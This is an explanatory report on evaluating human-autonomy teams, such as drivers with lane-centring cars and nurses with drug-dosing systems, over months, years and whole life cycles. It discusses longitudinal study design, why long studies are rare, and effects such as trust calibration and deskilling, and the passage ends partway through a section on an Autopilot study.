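# Evaluating human-autonomy teams over months, years and whole life cycles

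## Human-autonomy teams, life cycles and what a short demonstration shows

A human-autonomy team consists of one or more people and one or more autonomous systems, each with its own role, that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Examples include a pilot working with an aircraft that can intervene for them and a programmer working with a software agent. Most of what researchers know about these teams comes from short demonstrations, which last from minutes to a few days and usually involve new users, a chosen task and a fixed version of the system. Longer evaluations are meant to show what happens to the team after that.

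One example of a human-autonomy team is a driver and a car with lane centring, which steers to keep the car in its lane, and adaptive cruise control, which brakes and accelerates to manage speed and distance. Engineers class this combination as Level 2 automation, which means the driver has to watch the road and take over when the technology fails. On the first day, the driver does not know how the car will behave where the lane markings have faded, and watches closely. A year later, the driver has made the same commute a few hundred times. The manufacturer may have sent out several software updates, and a garage may have replaced the windscreen and the camera behind it. The driver, the car and the division of work between them may all have changed, and a test on the first day could not have recorded those changes.

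In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) studied thirty people who had never used Level 2 automation. Each commuted in one of five car models for six to eight weeks while cameras filmed the driver and the road. One day a week, the drivers were told to leave the automation off, as a baseline. System warnings became more frequent over the weeks. These warnings often come when a driver looks away from the road or holds the wheel too lightly, so the rise may mean that drivers became less attentive. It may also mean that they had come to treat the warning as a routine prompt, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of warnings alone. A first-day test would have measured only the early, lower rate.

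### What makes it a team

The most commonly used criteria come from a review of 76 experiments. O'Neill's *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* lists them: the members must work interdependently toward a common goal, the machine must have a unique role on the team, and it must have a degree of agency. The lane-centring car easily meets the interdependence criterion, since neither the car nor the driver completes the commute as planned if the other fails. It also has its own role, the moment-to-moment steering, but whether it has agency is harder to settle.

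Researchers commonly place agency on a ten-level scale of automation. The experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools* illustrates some of the levels. Participants worked with four software agents to identify targets on a mission map. At level 1 the agents detected an object but didn't help identify it, and at level 4 they suggested what it was. At level 5 the agents marked the target and the person confirmed or changed the mark. At level 7 they marked it and went ahead, though the person could step in to change the result. O'Neill's cut-off for a team lies between levels 4 and 5, where the machine goes from advising to acting.

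Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, distinguish autonomy from automation, which they describe as technology that does a narrow, well-defined job under conditions its designer or operator fixed beforehand. An autonomous system has some authority to direct its own actions and can respond to situations nobody designed it for. They give the example of a pilot who readily relies on an autopilot, setting heading and altitude much as one picks a floor in a lift, but who would be very unwilling to fly a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. A single product can combine automation and autonomy, as does a US Air Force system they discuss, which lets one operator direct several unmanned vehicles. Its pre-agreed reactions to foreseen events count as automation, while its reallocation of vehicles to meet a novel demand counts as autonomy.

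By that standard lane centring is a borderline case, closer to the autopilot than to the wingman. Before calling it a team, Lyons and colleagues would also require high agency, communication, a machine whose intentions the person can read, shared mental models (a common understanding of the task and of who does what) and interdependence. They also concede that the distinction between automation and autonomy "lies in the eye of the human beholder". If so, the same car could change category as its driver gets used to it, even if its software stays the same. This is a reason to include borderline systems in an evaluation, since drivers can grow careless with a machine however it is classified.

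Whether to call a machine a teammate at all is a separate, ongoing dispute, and a human-factors journal published a set of essays on it, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025). The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team*, thinks even "partner" is a mistake because it anthropomorphises the machine. A human partner has feelings to consider, he says, whereas with AI only the answers matter. A presentation hosted by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, argued the opposite, that an AI teammate should not interact as a human one does but that this alone does not make it a tool. Users are divided too. In one survey that Lyons and colleagues report, about a third of workers regarded the intelligent technology they worked with as a teammate.

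Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, object to the name "human-autonomy team" because "autonomy" might refer to the machine's autonomy, the person's, or the degree of freedom in their relationship. They also find that O'Neill's criteria focus on what the technology can do and give too little attention to how team members support each other. This matters in practice because an evaluator who sees the machine only as a tool will tend to measure its output and reliability, and may never record whether the person and the machine pass each other information in time. The definition used here requires only mutual dependence and separate roles, and does not imply that the machine has feelings or loyalties.

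### The life cycle, and who works with the system

A system's life cycle consists of design, testing, deployment, operation, maintenance and updating, and decommissioning. Different people work with the system at each stage, and some of them do not know the person who operates it.

| Stage | Who works with the system | In the case of the lane-centring car |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Designers, engineers | Decide how long a driver may look away before a warning sounds |
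| Testing | Test drivers, human-factors researchers | Look for roads and situations in which handovers go wrong |
| Deployment | Trainers, sellers, first users | Explain to a buyer what the car will not do |
| Operation | Operators | Drive to work and back |
| Maintenance and updating | Technicians, software engineers | Recalibrate a camera, send out a new version |
| Decommissioning | Owners, manufacturers, dismantlers | End software support, move drivers to another system |

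Official definitions tend to cover the early stages of a system's life most fully. Human-systems integration is the practice of building human considerations into a system's design and introduction. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes it as starting with early operational concepts and continuing through research, design, development and operations. Its definition does not mention maintenance or retirement.

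Lyons and colleagues point out that teams also have a life cycle. It need not match the machine's. For example, someone who buys a used car with lane centring forms a new team with an old system, while a driver who replaces an old car with a new model brings along habits learned in the old one.

### Duration, repetition and coverage

People often call a study "long-term" or "longitudinal" to mean that it spans a long time, measures the same thing repeatedly, or covers several stages of the life cycle. A study can have any one of these properties without the others.

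A study can easily cover a long period by asking people to look back. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, researchers interviewed Tesla drivers about their own use. Some reported that they had become complacent with the standard Autopilot over time, in one instance going 44 miles without looking up. These accounts cover a long stretch of driving, but they rely on memory, and nobody measured the drivers' attention when they were new to the car. Stored data can have a similar weakness. Kjærup, Skov and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Studies in HCI Research*, reviewed 106 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction and found several that analysed more than a year of existing records. One of these papers warned that its measures were snapshots and could not support strong causal claims.

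Researchers can also repeat measurements without studying change over time. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, every participant worked at all four levels of automation, and the researchers compared outcomes such as trust, workload and coordination across the levels. They varied the order of the levels between participants to spread the effects of practice and fatigue evenly. This is good experimental design for comparing the levels, but it removes the changes over time that a longitudinal study sets out to observe. Repeated measurements may also span only a short period. All 106 papers in the review by Kjærup and colleagues reported a longitudinal study, but 16 of them covered 14 days or fewer.

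An evaluation can cover every stage of a system's life cycle without following anyone over time. Suppose that a hospital safety officer spends one week studying a system that proposes and adjusts drug doses. The officer interviews six people once each: an engineer who designed the system, a tester, the trainer who introduced it, a nurse who uses it, the technician who installs its updates and the manager who is planning its replacement. The officer might well discover that the nurse never hears about the updates, which would be useful to know, but will not learn whether the nurse's skill or trust has changed.

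Cooper and colleagues took repeated measurements over a span of weeks, during only one stage, ordinary operation. That was sensible for their questions, but their results do not show what happens to a driver after a major update.

### Two measurements or three

A longitudinal study measures the same people, teams or sites on the same variables at several points in time. Sources disagree on how many points are needed. Trochim, in *Time in Research*, a widely used methods text, accepts a minimum of two waves (rounds of measurement). Ployhart and Ward (2011), in *The "Quick Start Guide" for Conducting and Publishing Longitudinal Research*, insist on at least three. They argue that with two waves it is hard to tell true change from measurement error, and that no analysis can recover the shape of the change, since any two points lie on a straight line. In their worked example, new employees' job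 satisfaction falls steeply for three months and then levels off. Measuring only in months 1 and 12 would wrongly suggest a steady decline. Three waves can also mislead if they are badly spaced. They exaggerate the fall if they all come in the first three months, and understate it if they all come in the last three.

Parsons and McCormick (2024), in *Limitations of two time point data for understanding individual differences*, quantified this objection by simulation. They generated 1,000 artificial samples of 200 people with known rates of change, then tried to recover those rates from the first two, three, four or five waves of measurement. Two waves gave unbiased estimates of the average change, though these varied more from sample to sample than estimates from more waves. The estimates of individual change were poor, correlating with the true rates at 0.41 for two waves and 0.57 for three.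 Making the samples ten times larger did not improve the typical result.

A reply followed within months, and McCormick was one of its authors. Brandmaier, Lindenberger and McCormick (2024), in *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change*, observed that each added wave in the simulation had also made the study a year longer. They separated the two effects with a formula for the error variance of a person's estimated rate of change:

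σ²(eff) = σ²(E) / [ Σt² − σ²(I) · (Σt)² / (M · σ²(I) + σ²(E)) ]

Here M is the number of waves, t the times at which they fall, σ²(E) the error variance of a single measurement and σ²(I) the variance in people's starting levels. The times are squared, so lengthening a study usually helps more than adding waves within the same period. The authors set both variances to 1 and the variance of the true rates to 0.25. With these values, two waves a year apart give a correlation of about 0.38 between estimated and true rates. Two waves four years apart give about 0.85, and five yearly waves over the same four years give only about 0.88.

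The reply is correct under its assumptions, which include change in a straight line. Brandmaier and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a design with a wave in the middle loses less when participants drop out. There is little reason to expect human-autonomy teams to change in a straight line. Part of any early reaction may be a novelty effect, a change caused by newness that fades with use, and a software update can shift behaviour overnight. Three waves are therefore a sensible minimum for describing how a team changes. Two can be enough for a narrower question, such as whether average performance differs before and after a training course, and they work best when far apart and carefully measured.

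### What a short demonstration can and cannot establish

Short demonstrations are still the right way to answer some questions. They can show whether the system runs at all in the intended setting, and whether a person can work with it after the planned amount of training. They are also an inexpensive way to find hazards early. If four drivers out of ten misread the symbol that means the steering assistance has switched off, the designers need to change the symbol rather than observe its use for a year, which would only expose more people to the hazard.

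The greatest strength of short experiments is controlled comparison. As Cooper and colleagues explain, an experimenter can change one factor, hold the rest constant and so make confident claims about cause, which is difficult when drivers decide for themselves when to switch the automation on. One experiment that Lyons and colleagues describe put a software agent into one of three roles in a simulated drone crew. The mixed crews performed as well as all-human crews of novices and worse than crews with an expert member. Effective teams volunteer information to one another, and the mixed crews did this less, a difference that a long field study would not have isolated as cleanly.

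A demonstration can prove that a hazard exists, but it is much weaker evidence that there is none. If 30 handovers from car to driver all go well, the true failure rate could still be nearly one in ten, at 95 per cent confidence. Even that assumes the 30 resemble handovers on ordinary roads, which they often will not. The research that O'Neill reviewed took place in laboratories, with student teams formed for the study and little at stake, and it almost never examined how outcomes change over time.

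Even a well-established short-term effect may not carry over to everyday use. Several simulator studies had found that automation makes drivers tired through boredom, but Cooper and colleagues found no significant increase in visible signs of fatigue when people used automation on real commutes, compared with days when the same people drove without it. Claims about how tired commuters become therefore need evidence from commuters. Longer use may explain the difference from the simulator results, but the commuters could also choose when to use the system and could turn on the radio.

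Claims about trust are especially hard to support with a short demonstration. The National Academies adopt a standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust calibration is the degree to which a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do. A driver who reads email behind the wheel of a Level 2 car trusts it too much, and one who is afraid to switch it on may trust it too little. A smooth demonstration may lead people to trust a system too much. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for decision support, describes a "fluency trap" that often inflates trust without improving decisions.

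Calibration also depends on both the driver's trust, which changes with experience, and the car's capability, which changes with updates, worn sensors and unfamiliar roads. A driver whose trust was well matched to the car in March can be overconfident in September, with the same level of trust, because the car has become worse at something. A first-day questionnaire measures only the driver's trust, and only once. For the same reason, a demonstration cannot support a claim that a benefit will last, that people will keep the skill to work without the system, or that technicians can maintain it safely.

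## Why studies of weeks, years or whole life cycles are rare

Researchers have rarely followed human-autonomy teams long enough to learn whether benefits and skills last. Reviews of the field report this shortage, although they define a team differently and most give no figures for study length. Some causes are technical, such as prototypes that break down after a few days. Others are the cost of staff, the loss of participants and the way organisations divide responsibility for a system.

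### What the reviews counted

All 76 studies in O'Neill's review were laboratory experiments. Field studies and case studies were eligible, but none met the review's criteria. The review excluded physical robots. Of the 76 experiments, 57 simulated military or emergency tasks. Seventy measured performance and 24 measured trust, though rarely over time.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a larger and more recent review by Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), covered 104 peer-reviewed experiments on human-AI teaming with human participants, from 2015 to 2025. Games made up 19 per cent, aviation and defence 12 per cent, emergency response 11 per cent and healthcare 9 per cent. They see a shift since 2020 from controlled demonstrations towards applied, higher-stakes work. However, they sorted studies by task setting or intended use, so a simulated triage exercise could count as healthcare.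 They don't tally study length, so their figures can't show whether studies have become longer. They call for longitudinal field studies.

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) sorts 54 experiments by where they took place. Of these, 29 used experimental or simulation set-ups, 17 used commercial games, six used games built for the study and two took place in educational settings. No category covers people doing their ordinary jobs. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used wider criteria that allowed field deployments and interviews, and collected 133 studies from 2007 to 2024. Most examined how teams divide tasks and learn to coordinate. The review describes team formation and long-term improvement as "significantly underexplored".

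Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, are among the few to count directly how many works observed more than one episode of collaboration. Only 11 of the 50 works they reviewed did, even though they were studying how people and AI adapt to each other. They chose the works to cover as many mechanisms as possible, so 22 per cent is not an estimate for the whole field.

Long-term studies are more common in social robotics. In *Long-term interactions with social robots*, Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues (2025) found 120 from 2003 to 2023, or about six a year, with a strong focus on real-world settings and robots that operated autonomously. They counted a study as long-term if the same users met the robot for more than three sessions across three consecutive days, so a study that only just qualified would still be a short demonstration. They also found few studies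 in workplaces, where most of the teams that concern an employer or a regulator would be.

The fullest figures on duration come from Kjærup and colleagues. They found their 106 papers by searching the proceedings of the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, from 1982 to 2019, for the word "longitudinal", and sorted them by duration:

| Duration | Papers |
|---|---|
| Two weeks or less | 16 |
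| Two to four weeks | 12 |
| One to eleven months | 31 |
| A year or more | 25 |
| Not stated | 22 |

Only a little over half of the 106 papers discussed change or stability. The count excludes another seven that only recommended a longitudinal study. The total comes to fewer than three papers a year. It misses long studies described by a word other than "longitudinal", as some ethnographies are, and it includes studies of social networks and discussion forums that have little to do with autonomous systems.

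These totals can't simply be added together, because the reviews overlap and differ in what they count as relevant. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, sorted 86 papers by title and abstract, then read them in full. The full text changed their judgement of whether a paper was core evidence on human-AI teaming in 40 cases. They had picked papers where such errors were likely to matter, so an ordinary review may contain fewer. Even so, a count of "human-AI teams" may include both one person taking advice from a program and a hospital crew coordinating around one, which would need quite different long-term studies.

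### Prototypes that break down

Researchers have detailed measurements for only one of the usual explanations for the shortage of long studies, unreliable prototypes. They often mention cost, attrition (the loss of participants, teams or sites) and software updates, but seldom quantify them. Explanations involving grants, data access and contracts rest mostly on reasoning about how institutions work.

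A study lasting several months needs a system that works on most days without its engineers present. The best evidence on how hard this is comes from robots. In *The STRANDS Project*, Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016) placed mobile robots in the offices of a security company in England and in a care home for elderly people in Vienna. The robots checked whether fire exits were open, guided visitors and accompanied walking therapy. The researchers recorded how long each robot ran before it failed beyond recovery or needed an expert's help, and how much of its permitted working time it spent on tasks.

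| Deployment | Longest run | Separate runs | Share of permitted time spent on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care home, 2014 | 7 days 3 hours | 18 | 39% |
| Security, 2014 | 6 days 19 hours | 18 | 18% |
| Care home, 2015 | 15 days 6 hours | 5 | 54% |
| Security, 2015 | 28 days | 2 | 51% |

The target was 15 days in 2014 and 30 days in 2015. Most of the 2014 failures came from the project's own software, which crashed or froze. The team then changed how it built and tested that software, and in 2015 only two of the seven runs ended because of bugs in it. Four others ended because of faults elsewhere in the hardware or software, and one ended because a decorator switched the robot off.

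The average run lasted about 28 hours in 2014 and about nine days in 2015. In a 90-day study, someone would have had to restart or repair a robot more than 70 times at the 2014 rate and about ten times at the 2015 rate. The 2014 rate would require an engineer on site almost every day, while at the 2015 rate an engineer on call could be enough.

Other projects reached similar limits. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (Kunze, Hawes and colleagues, 2018) surveys robots that had operated for days, months or years. The longest uninterrupted runs by indoor service robots that attempted continuous operation were the 28 days above and 13 days by a Willow Garage robot. The survey identifies integration as a central difficulty because navigation, perception and planning may each work alone, but there is no standard way to make them work together. *Sobi* (2021) describes a guide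 robot with monitoring software that restarts failed components. The robot patrolled 66.6 kilometres indoors over 16 days and charged itself between patrols.

All these figures date from 2021 or earlier, and newer robots may last longer. The figures also have little bearing on software agents, which have no motors, bumpers or charging docks to fail, so reliability probably explains less of the shortage of long studies with those agents.

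A study of people also doesn't always need a machine that runs without a break. Hawes and colleagues compare their robots with the CoBots, four robots that made 3,199 runs over three years. The average CoBot run lasted only 23 minutes, and the robots could not charge themselves. Still, someone who worked in the same building could have met one repeatedly over the three years, as a study of trust or habit requires. Breakdowns therefore make long studies more expensive, but not impossible.

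### Hidden human help

In some short experiments, a hidden researcher speaks or types for the machine while participants believe they are dealing with software. Some of the 76 experiments in O'Neill's review used this "Wizard of Oz" technique. It lets researchers study machines that nobody can build yet, but it is better suited to hour-long sessions than to studies lasting weeks or months.

Using a hidden human operator to simulate the autonomous system becomes impractical over months. An experiment with 40 one-hour sessions needs 40 hours of the operator's time. A six-month deployment with one team, eight hours a day on weekdays, needs about 1,040 hours, and a second team would double that. The operator would also get better at the job, get tired and take holidays. If the participants' trust rose in the fourth month, it might be because the operator had improved.

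Real robots can depend on people in less obvious ways. When something pressed the bumper of a STRANDS robot, a safety cut-off stopped it from driving, and it asked people nearby to push it clear. Hawes and colleagues logged 325 of these recovery attempts in the 2015 deployments, counting repeated requests, or about five a day. In 177 cases the robot then drove on without another failure within a minute or a metre. Only expert intervention or an unrecoverable failure ended a run, so a robot could get help from a passer-by and continue the same run. The 28-day record is therefore for running without engineers, in a building where the robot could ask other people for help.

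That is a fair way to measure robustness, but an evaluation of the team should also include the people who push the robot. A receptionist who frees it twice a morning is doing extra work, and may stop in the third month. Research on self-driving cars has a similar gap. One vehicle in the survey by Kunze and colleagues covered 6,000 miles in six months and drove 98.2 per cent of the distance autonomously, so a person drove about 108 miles. An evaluator of the team would want to know when the person took over, and whether they did so more slowly or less often over the six months.

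Even in the longest deployments, researchers tended to measure the machine, so a robot may run for a month without anyone finding out how the people working with it changed. Hawes and colleagues note that neither of their two measures captures the quality of the service, and they left most of the evaluation by users to later publications. Kunze and colleagues found that interaction with people was only partly built into most long-running systems outside the service domain.

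### Staff, participants and attrition

Long studies need staff to recruit participants, answer their questions, repair equipment and collect data at each wave, and the staff must be paid between waves too. Kjærup and colleagues name labour and attrition among the main obstacles, but give no costs. The paper on the STRANDS robots, which reports 104 days of operation, has 33 authors, a crude indication of how much labour is involved.

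The CHI papers contain some indirect evidence that the work of keeping a system running limits the length of studies. Among papers that presented a new interface and stated how long the study lasted, 18 out of 21 studies ran for less than a month. By contrast, 17 of the papers that aimed to understand users covered a year or more, and some of these used existing records from social networks and similar services. This pattern fits the explanation, since researchers can watch for longer when someone else runs the system. It does not prove it, because the two groups of papers also ask different questions. Someone testing a new text-entry method, for example, may only need to know when typing speed levels off.

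Attrition is especially damaging for research on teams. Suppose 5 per cent of participants leave a study each month because they change jobs, lose interest or dislike the system. After a year, 54 per cent remain. If each team has three members who leave independently of one another, only about 16 per cent of the teams still have all their original members. A study that needs 30 intact teams at the end would have to start with about 190. Participants are also unlikely to leave at random. If the people who distrust the machine leave first, average trust will rise even if nobody's opinion has changed. Statistical methods can correct for some of this bias, but the sample will still be smaller.

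The 5 per cent is an assumption, since reviews of human-autonomy teams do not report typical dropout rates. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a workshop proposal, lists recruitment and retention among the reasons longitudinal studies are difficult, but does not measure either.

Some settings reduce the problem. *Robots in the moral loop* describes a three-month study in which 62 military cadets worked with an assistant on command-and-control tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 21 cadets to a human assistant and 41 to a robot that offered the same support. The exercise was part of a course, which provided a timetable, a room and a reason to attend. However, the sample was narrow, with an average age of 19, and courses end with the term. An employer would learn only a little from this study about what happens to experienced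 staff after two years.

### Updates, grants and deadlines

A long study can also outlast the system it evaluates. If researchers recruit a hospital in January, collect data for a year and publish 12 months later, the hospital may by then be using a version that nobody has studied. Long and colleagues mention that a long-term research system has to survive bugs, updates and shifting user needs. Even within one project, the STRANDS team reworked its robots' software between the 2014 and 2015 deployments, so the 2014 failure rates were out of date before the paper appeared. Commercial AI products now change even faster. This discourages anyone who sees a study only as a way to judge one version, although findings about how people adapt may remain useful after the software has changed.

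Grants can limit how long a study runs. A team with a three-year grant might spend six months on hiring and ethical approval, a year building a working system, and six months on analysis and writing. That leaves one year for observation, and any delay in building the system shortens it. Doctoral students face the same constraint at greater personal risk, because a failed deployment in the third year may leave them with nothing to publish.

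Publication deadlines probably also discourage long studies. A laboratory that can finish an experiment in one term can submit it to the next annual conference, while a two-year study takes longer to produce a single paper. Long and colleagues note that AI has made it much cheaper to turn an idea into a working prototype. That could free money for longer studies, but it also tempts researchers to build the next tool instead of continuing to study the last one. They say that universities and companies work to different timelines, but give no data on how much this matters. The 25 CHI papers that covered a year or more show that academic timetables do not prevent long studies altogether, though some of those papers used existing records and so did not have to wait for new data.

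### Restricted data and separate contracts

Logs, incident reports and repair records cover much of what happens to a team after deployment. Hospitals protect these records because they concern patients, armed forces because they reveal capabilities, and manufacturers because they may help a competitor or a claimant in court. Outside researchers may therefore have no access to them, and employees who do may be unable to publish studies based on them.

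Counting only published studies could make long-term studies seem rarer than they are. Private evaluations may be common, because companies have good commercial reasons to watch how customers use a product from month to month. The workshop planned by Long and colleagues included a panel of product managers and user researchers from industry, who were to discuss how they track behaviour over time. However, other organisations cannot learn from private evaluations, and outsiders cannot check whether a company measured users' skill and attention or only how often they came back.

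Separate contracts for developing, using and maintaining a system create a different problem. For the drug-dosing system from the previous section, the developer receives its final payment when the hospital accepts the system, the hospital pays nurses to treat patients, and a maintenance firm earns a fee for keeping the system available. If an update makes nurses check doses less carefully, the developer may have no right to observe them, the hospital may not know that the update took place, and the maintenance firm has still met its target. All three have done what they agreed to do, and although they would all benefit from a study that combined their records, none has a contract that pays for it.

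This argument is plausible, and anyone who commissions a system can check it against their own contracts. However, it is not backed by a count of how many studies failed for lack of data or because of how a contract was written.

### Are short studies a sensible use of limited money?

Perhaps researchers are right to prefer short studies. Measuring 40 people for one hour every month for a year takes 480 participant-hours, not counting any repairs. The same hours would cover twelve one-hour experiments with 40 people each, which could compare twelve designs under controlled conditions. Many prototypes never reach the market, and a year spent following one of them would be largely wasted.

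For a single project, this reasoning is often correct. Some longitudinal studies are also short for a good reason, since more sessions may add little to what the researchers want to know once performance has levelled off. Kjærup and colleagues found 20 papers that discussed whether performance had levelled off, which could happen within days or weeks for a new interface technique.

The defence is weaker for the field as a whole. More one-hour experiments make estimates of early behaviour more precise, but even a hundred would not show what happens in the sixth month. O'Neill collected 76 laboratory experiments, and another of the same type is likely to add less than one of the first good year-long studies of a team at work. A funder with money for twenty projects could reasonably choose eighteen short ones and two long ones, but choosing twenty short ones every year would be harder to defend.

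The people who save money by skipping a long study are also not always the ones who bear the risk. The laboratory saves a salary, but if nurses slowly lose the ability to calculate a dose, the hospital and its patients suffer the consequences years later, with no obvious link to the missing study. Choosing short studies can therefore be rational for each researcher and still leave too little evidence for those who use the system. Short studies are easiest to justify when a prototype is at an early stage and the harm would be small, and much harder to justify once thousands of people depend on the product every day.

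### Why whole-life studies are rarer still

A study that covers a whole life cycle faces all these obstacles and also needs data from more than one organisation. In the example of the car with lane centring, the manufacturer knows which software version the car runs, the garage knows when it replaced the windscreen and recalibrated the camera behind it, and the driver knows roughly how closely he or she watches the road. To find out whether a badly calibrated camera makes drivers more watchful or only annoys them, a researcher needs all three kinds of information about the same car in the same weeks.

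Any change of ownership can interrupt the record of how a car is used. The first owner's agreement to take part in a study does not bind the buyer, who may also use a different garage. The dismantler who eventually receives the car has no reason to ask how anyone drove it. A car can stay on the road for fifteen years or more, by which time the engineers who chose its warning intervals may have retired or moved to other firms. No single organisation is responsible for every stage, so none has both the authority and the budget to follow the system throughout.

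Large public buyers come closer to being able to study a whole life cycle. An air force may keep an aircraft from delivery to retirement, but it often buys the design from one company and some of the maintenance from another. Its training, operations and procurement departments may also keep separate records.

Research habits reinforce the division. Kargarnovin and colleagues sorted their 104 studies by nine aspects of teaming, such as performance, trust and communication. Maintenance and retirement are not among the nine, although the definition of performance includes consistency across updates. When Wang and colleagues write about the full life cycle, they mean the life of the team, from its formation to its later improvement, which a researcher could study without involving technicians.

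Space exploration is a partial exception. NASA's Opportunity rover had passed its 5,000th day on Mars when Kunze and colleagues wrote their survey. Planning software drafted a schedule for the rover each day and scientists on Earth refined it, so people and an autonomous system shared the work for well over a decade under one agency. Few employers have a single machine valuable enough to justify that much attention. The survey describes the rover's planning and navigation, but not how the scientists' trust, skills and working habits changed over those years.

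## Deciding what to look for and how long to watch

Long studies are expensive, so an evaluator has to choose which changes to follow before deciding how long to follow them. The best guide is the decision the evaluation will inform, usually whether to field a system, keep it or withdraw it. A change is worth following for months if some plausible result would alter that decision.

### Starting from the decision

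After a year of use, the hospital with the drug-dosing system might have to decide whether to renew the contract. A manager would probably not renew or cancel because nurses' average trust in the system had risen from 5.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. But the manager would have to act if nurses had caught nine out of ten wrong doses in a simulated exercise at the start and only six out of ten a year later. The evaluator should therefore measure error detection first, and trust mainly because it may help to explain changes in error detection.

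The effects to look for depend on the decision being made. Before fielding a system, an organisation mostly needs to know how long staff take to learn it and which early mistakes persist. Once the system is in use, whether people have stopped checking its work matters more. Loss of skill matters most when deciding whether to withdraw the system, because a hospital that switches it off needs nurses who can still calculate a dose.

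Before the first wave, it helps to write down what to measure, which way it is expected to change, how large a change would matter and what the organisation would do about it. The expected direction is worth recording because intuitions about automation can be wrong. In the experimental sessions of AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, workload was higher with Level 2 automation, and drivers may have paid more attention with it than without it, though one might expect them to relax when the car steers.

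### Effects that develop over time

Six effects account for much of what changes in a human-autonomy team after the first day.

| Effect | How it arises | Likely timescale | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Newness itself attracts interest or caution | Days to a few weeks | Early use of features that people later ignore |
| Learning | Practice improves people's speed and their predictions of what the system will do | A few uses to several weeks | Fewer errors and requests for help |
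| Trust calibration | Successes and failures change what people expect | Slow rises, sudden falls | More or less checking than the system's error rate warrants |
| Behavioural adaptation | People learn what the system does for them and what it tolerates | Weeks, and again after the system changes | Attention moves to other tasks |
| Deskilling | Skill fades without practice | Months to years | Worse results with the system switched off |
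| New routines and workarounds | People fit the system, faults included, into their work | Weeks to months | Steps that appear in no manual |

The timescales are rough, and the one for deskilling rests more on reasoning than on measurement. The effects also overlap. A nurse who checks fewer doses in the third month may have learned which ones need checking, or may have come to trust the system too much.

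Users' enthusiasm for a system can grow over time, although early results are usually distrusted because novelty may inflate them. In *Not Just Novelty*, Long and Gero (2024) followed 12 people for three weeks as they used a generative AI workflow for science communication. The users first explored what the workflow could do and which parts helped them. Once familiar with it, they could anticipate its outputs and rated it as more useful than before, so a one-day test would have underestimated its appeal.

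The best estimates of how long learning takes come from studies of drivers. *Long-term behavioural adaptation and learning curve of humans interacting with AVs* (Mbelekani and Yang, 2023) reviews several of them. In a month-long study of adaptive cruise control, most drivers said they had become comfortable after about two weeks, or 2,800 km. In another study, drivers used adaptive cruise control ten times over two months, and their understanding and trust had settled by the fifth use. With more highly automated cars, behaviour settled after the second round of use and understanding by the fifth.

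These results fit the power law of practice, which in its simplest form is:

T(N) = T(1) × N^(−b)

Here T(N) is the time a task takes on the Nth attempt, and b reflects how quickly the person learns. Every doubling of practice cuts the time by the same proportion. If b is 0.3, a task that takes 100 seconds on the first attempt takes 81 on the second, 66 on the fourth and 44 on the sixteenth. Most of the visible improvement comes early, so a few sessions are often enough to study learning.

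Trust changes with individual events as well as with practice. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that a failure lowers trust about 1.5 times as much as a success raises it. Trust in a fairly reliable machine will still tend to climb. If each success adds one unit of trust and each failure removes 1.5, a system that succeeds 19 times out of 20 gains 17.5 units every 20 uses. Real trust is not this simple, but the example shows why evaluators should expect slow growth with sudden drops and should record the date of every failure.

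A rise in confidence is not evidence of good calibration. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) describes a three-wave study in which people solved problems with AI. Their confidence in AI-assisted answers to one complex problem rose from 63.6 to 93.8 per cent, but their ability to solve problems independently did not improve to match. More confidence could be reasonable if the AI had become more accurate, but people who can't check an answer can't easily tell whether it has.

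Behavioural adaptation is a lasting change in how people act that comes from learning how the system behaves. It can look good or bad depending on the measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses usage logs of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions, so someone who looked only at approvals might mistake the change for giving up on oversight. Anthropic interprets it as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

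This is plausible, though the logs don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. The figure for 750 sessions also comes only from people who kept using the product that long, and they may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

Deskilling is easy to miss because performance can stay excellent for as long as the system works. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* reports interviews with sixty drivers in Australia, in which declining driving skill was one of four main themes. Interviews can't show how much skill the drivers lost or when. Measuring that requires a planned unaided test, in which people work with the system switched off. How quickly people lose a skill depends on how much they still practise it, so a nurse who still calculates one dose a week by hand should lose the skill more slowly than one who has stopped.

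New routines and workarounds are hard to specify in advance because nobody designed them. In *Feeding the Coffee Habit*, Lim, Robb and colleagues (2023) put a talking robot barista in a university common room for six weeks. One regular customer reported learning where to stand and how to speak to it. Others picked up the loyalty cards that gave access to free coffee but never filled in the online form to join the study. The researchers had not expected this and had to discard those people's data. Open questions and an occasional visit will reveal more of such behaviour than a fixed questionnaire.

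### Fewer escalations, less attention

The effects can also push a single measure in opposite directions, as they did in a study of Tesla's Autopilot. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) analysed a month of driving by each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each received a Model 3 and about an hour and a half of training. Together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention warnings.

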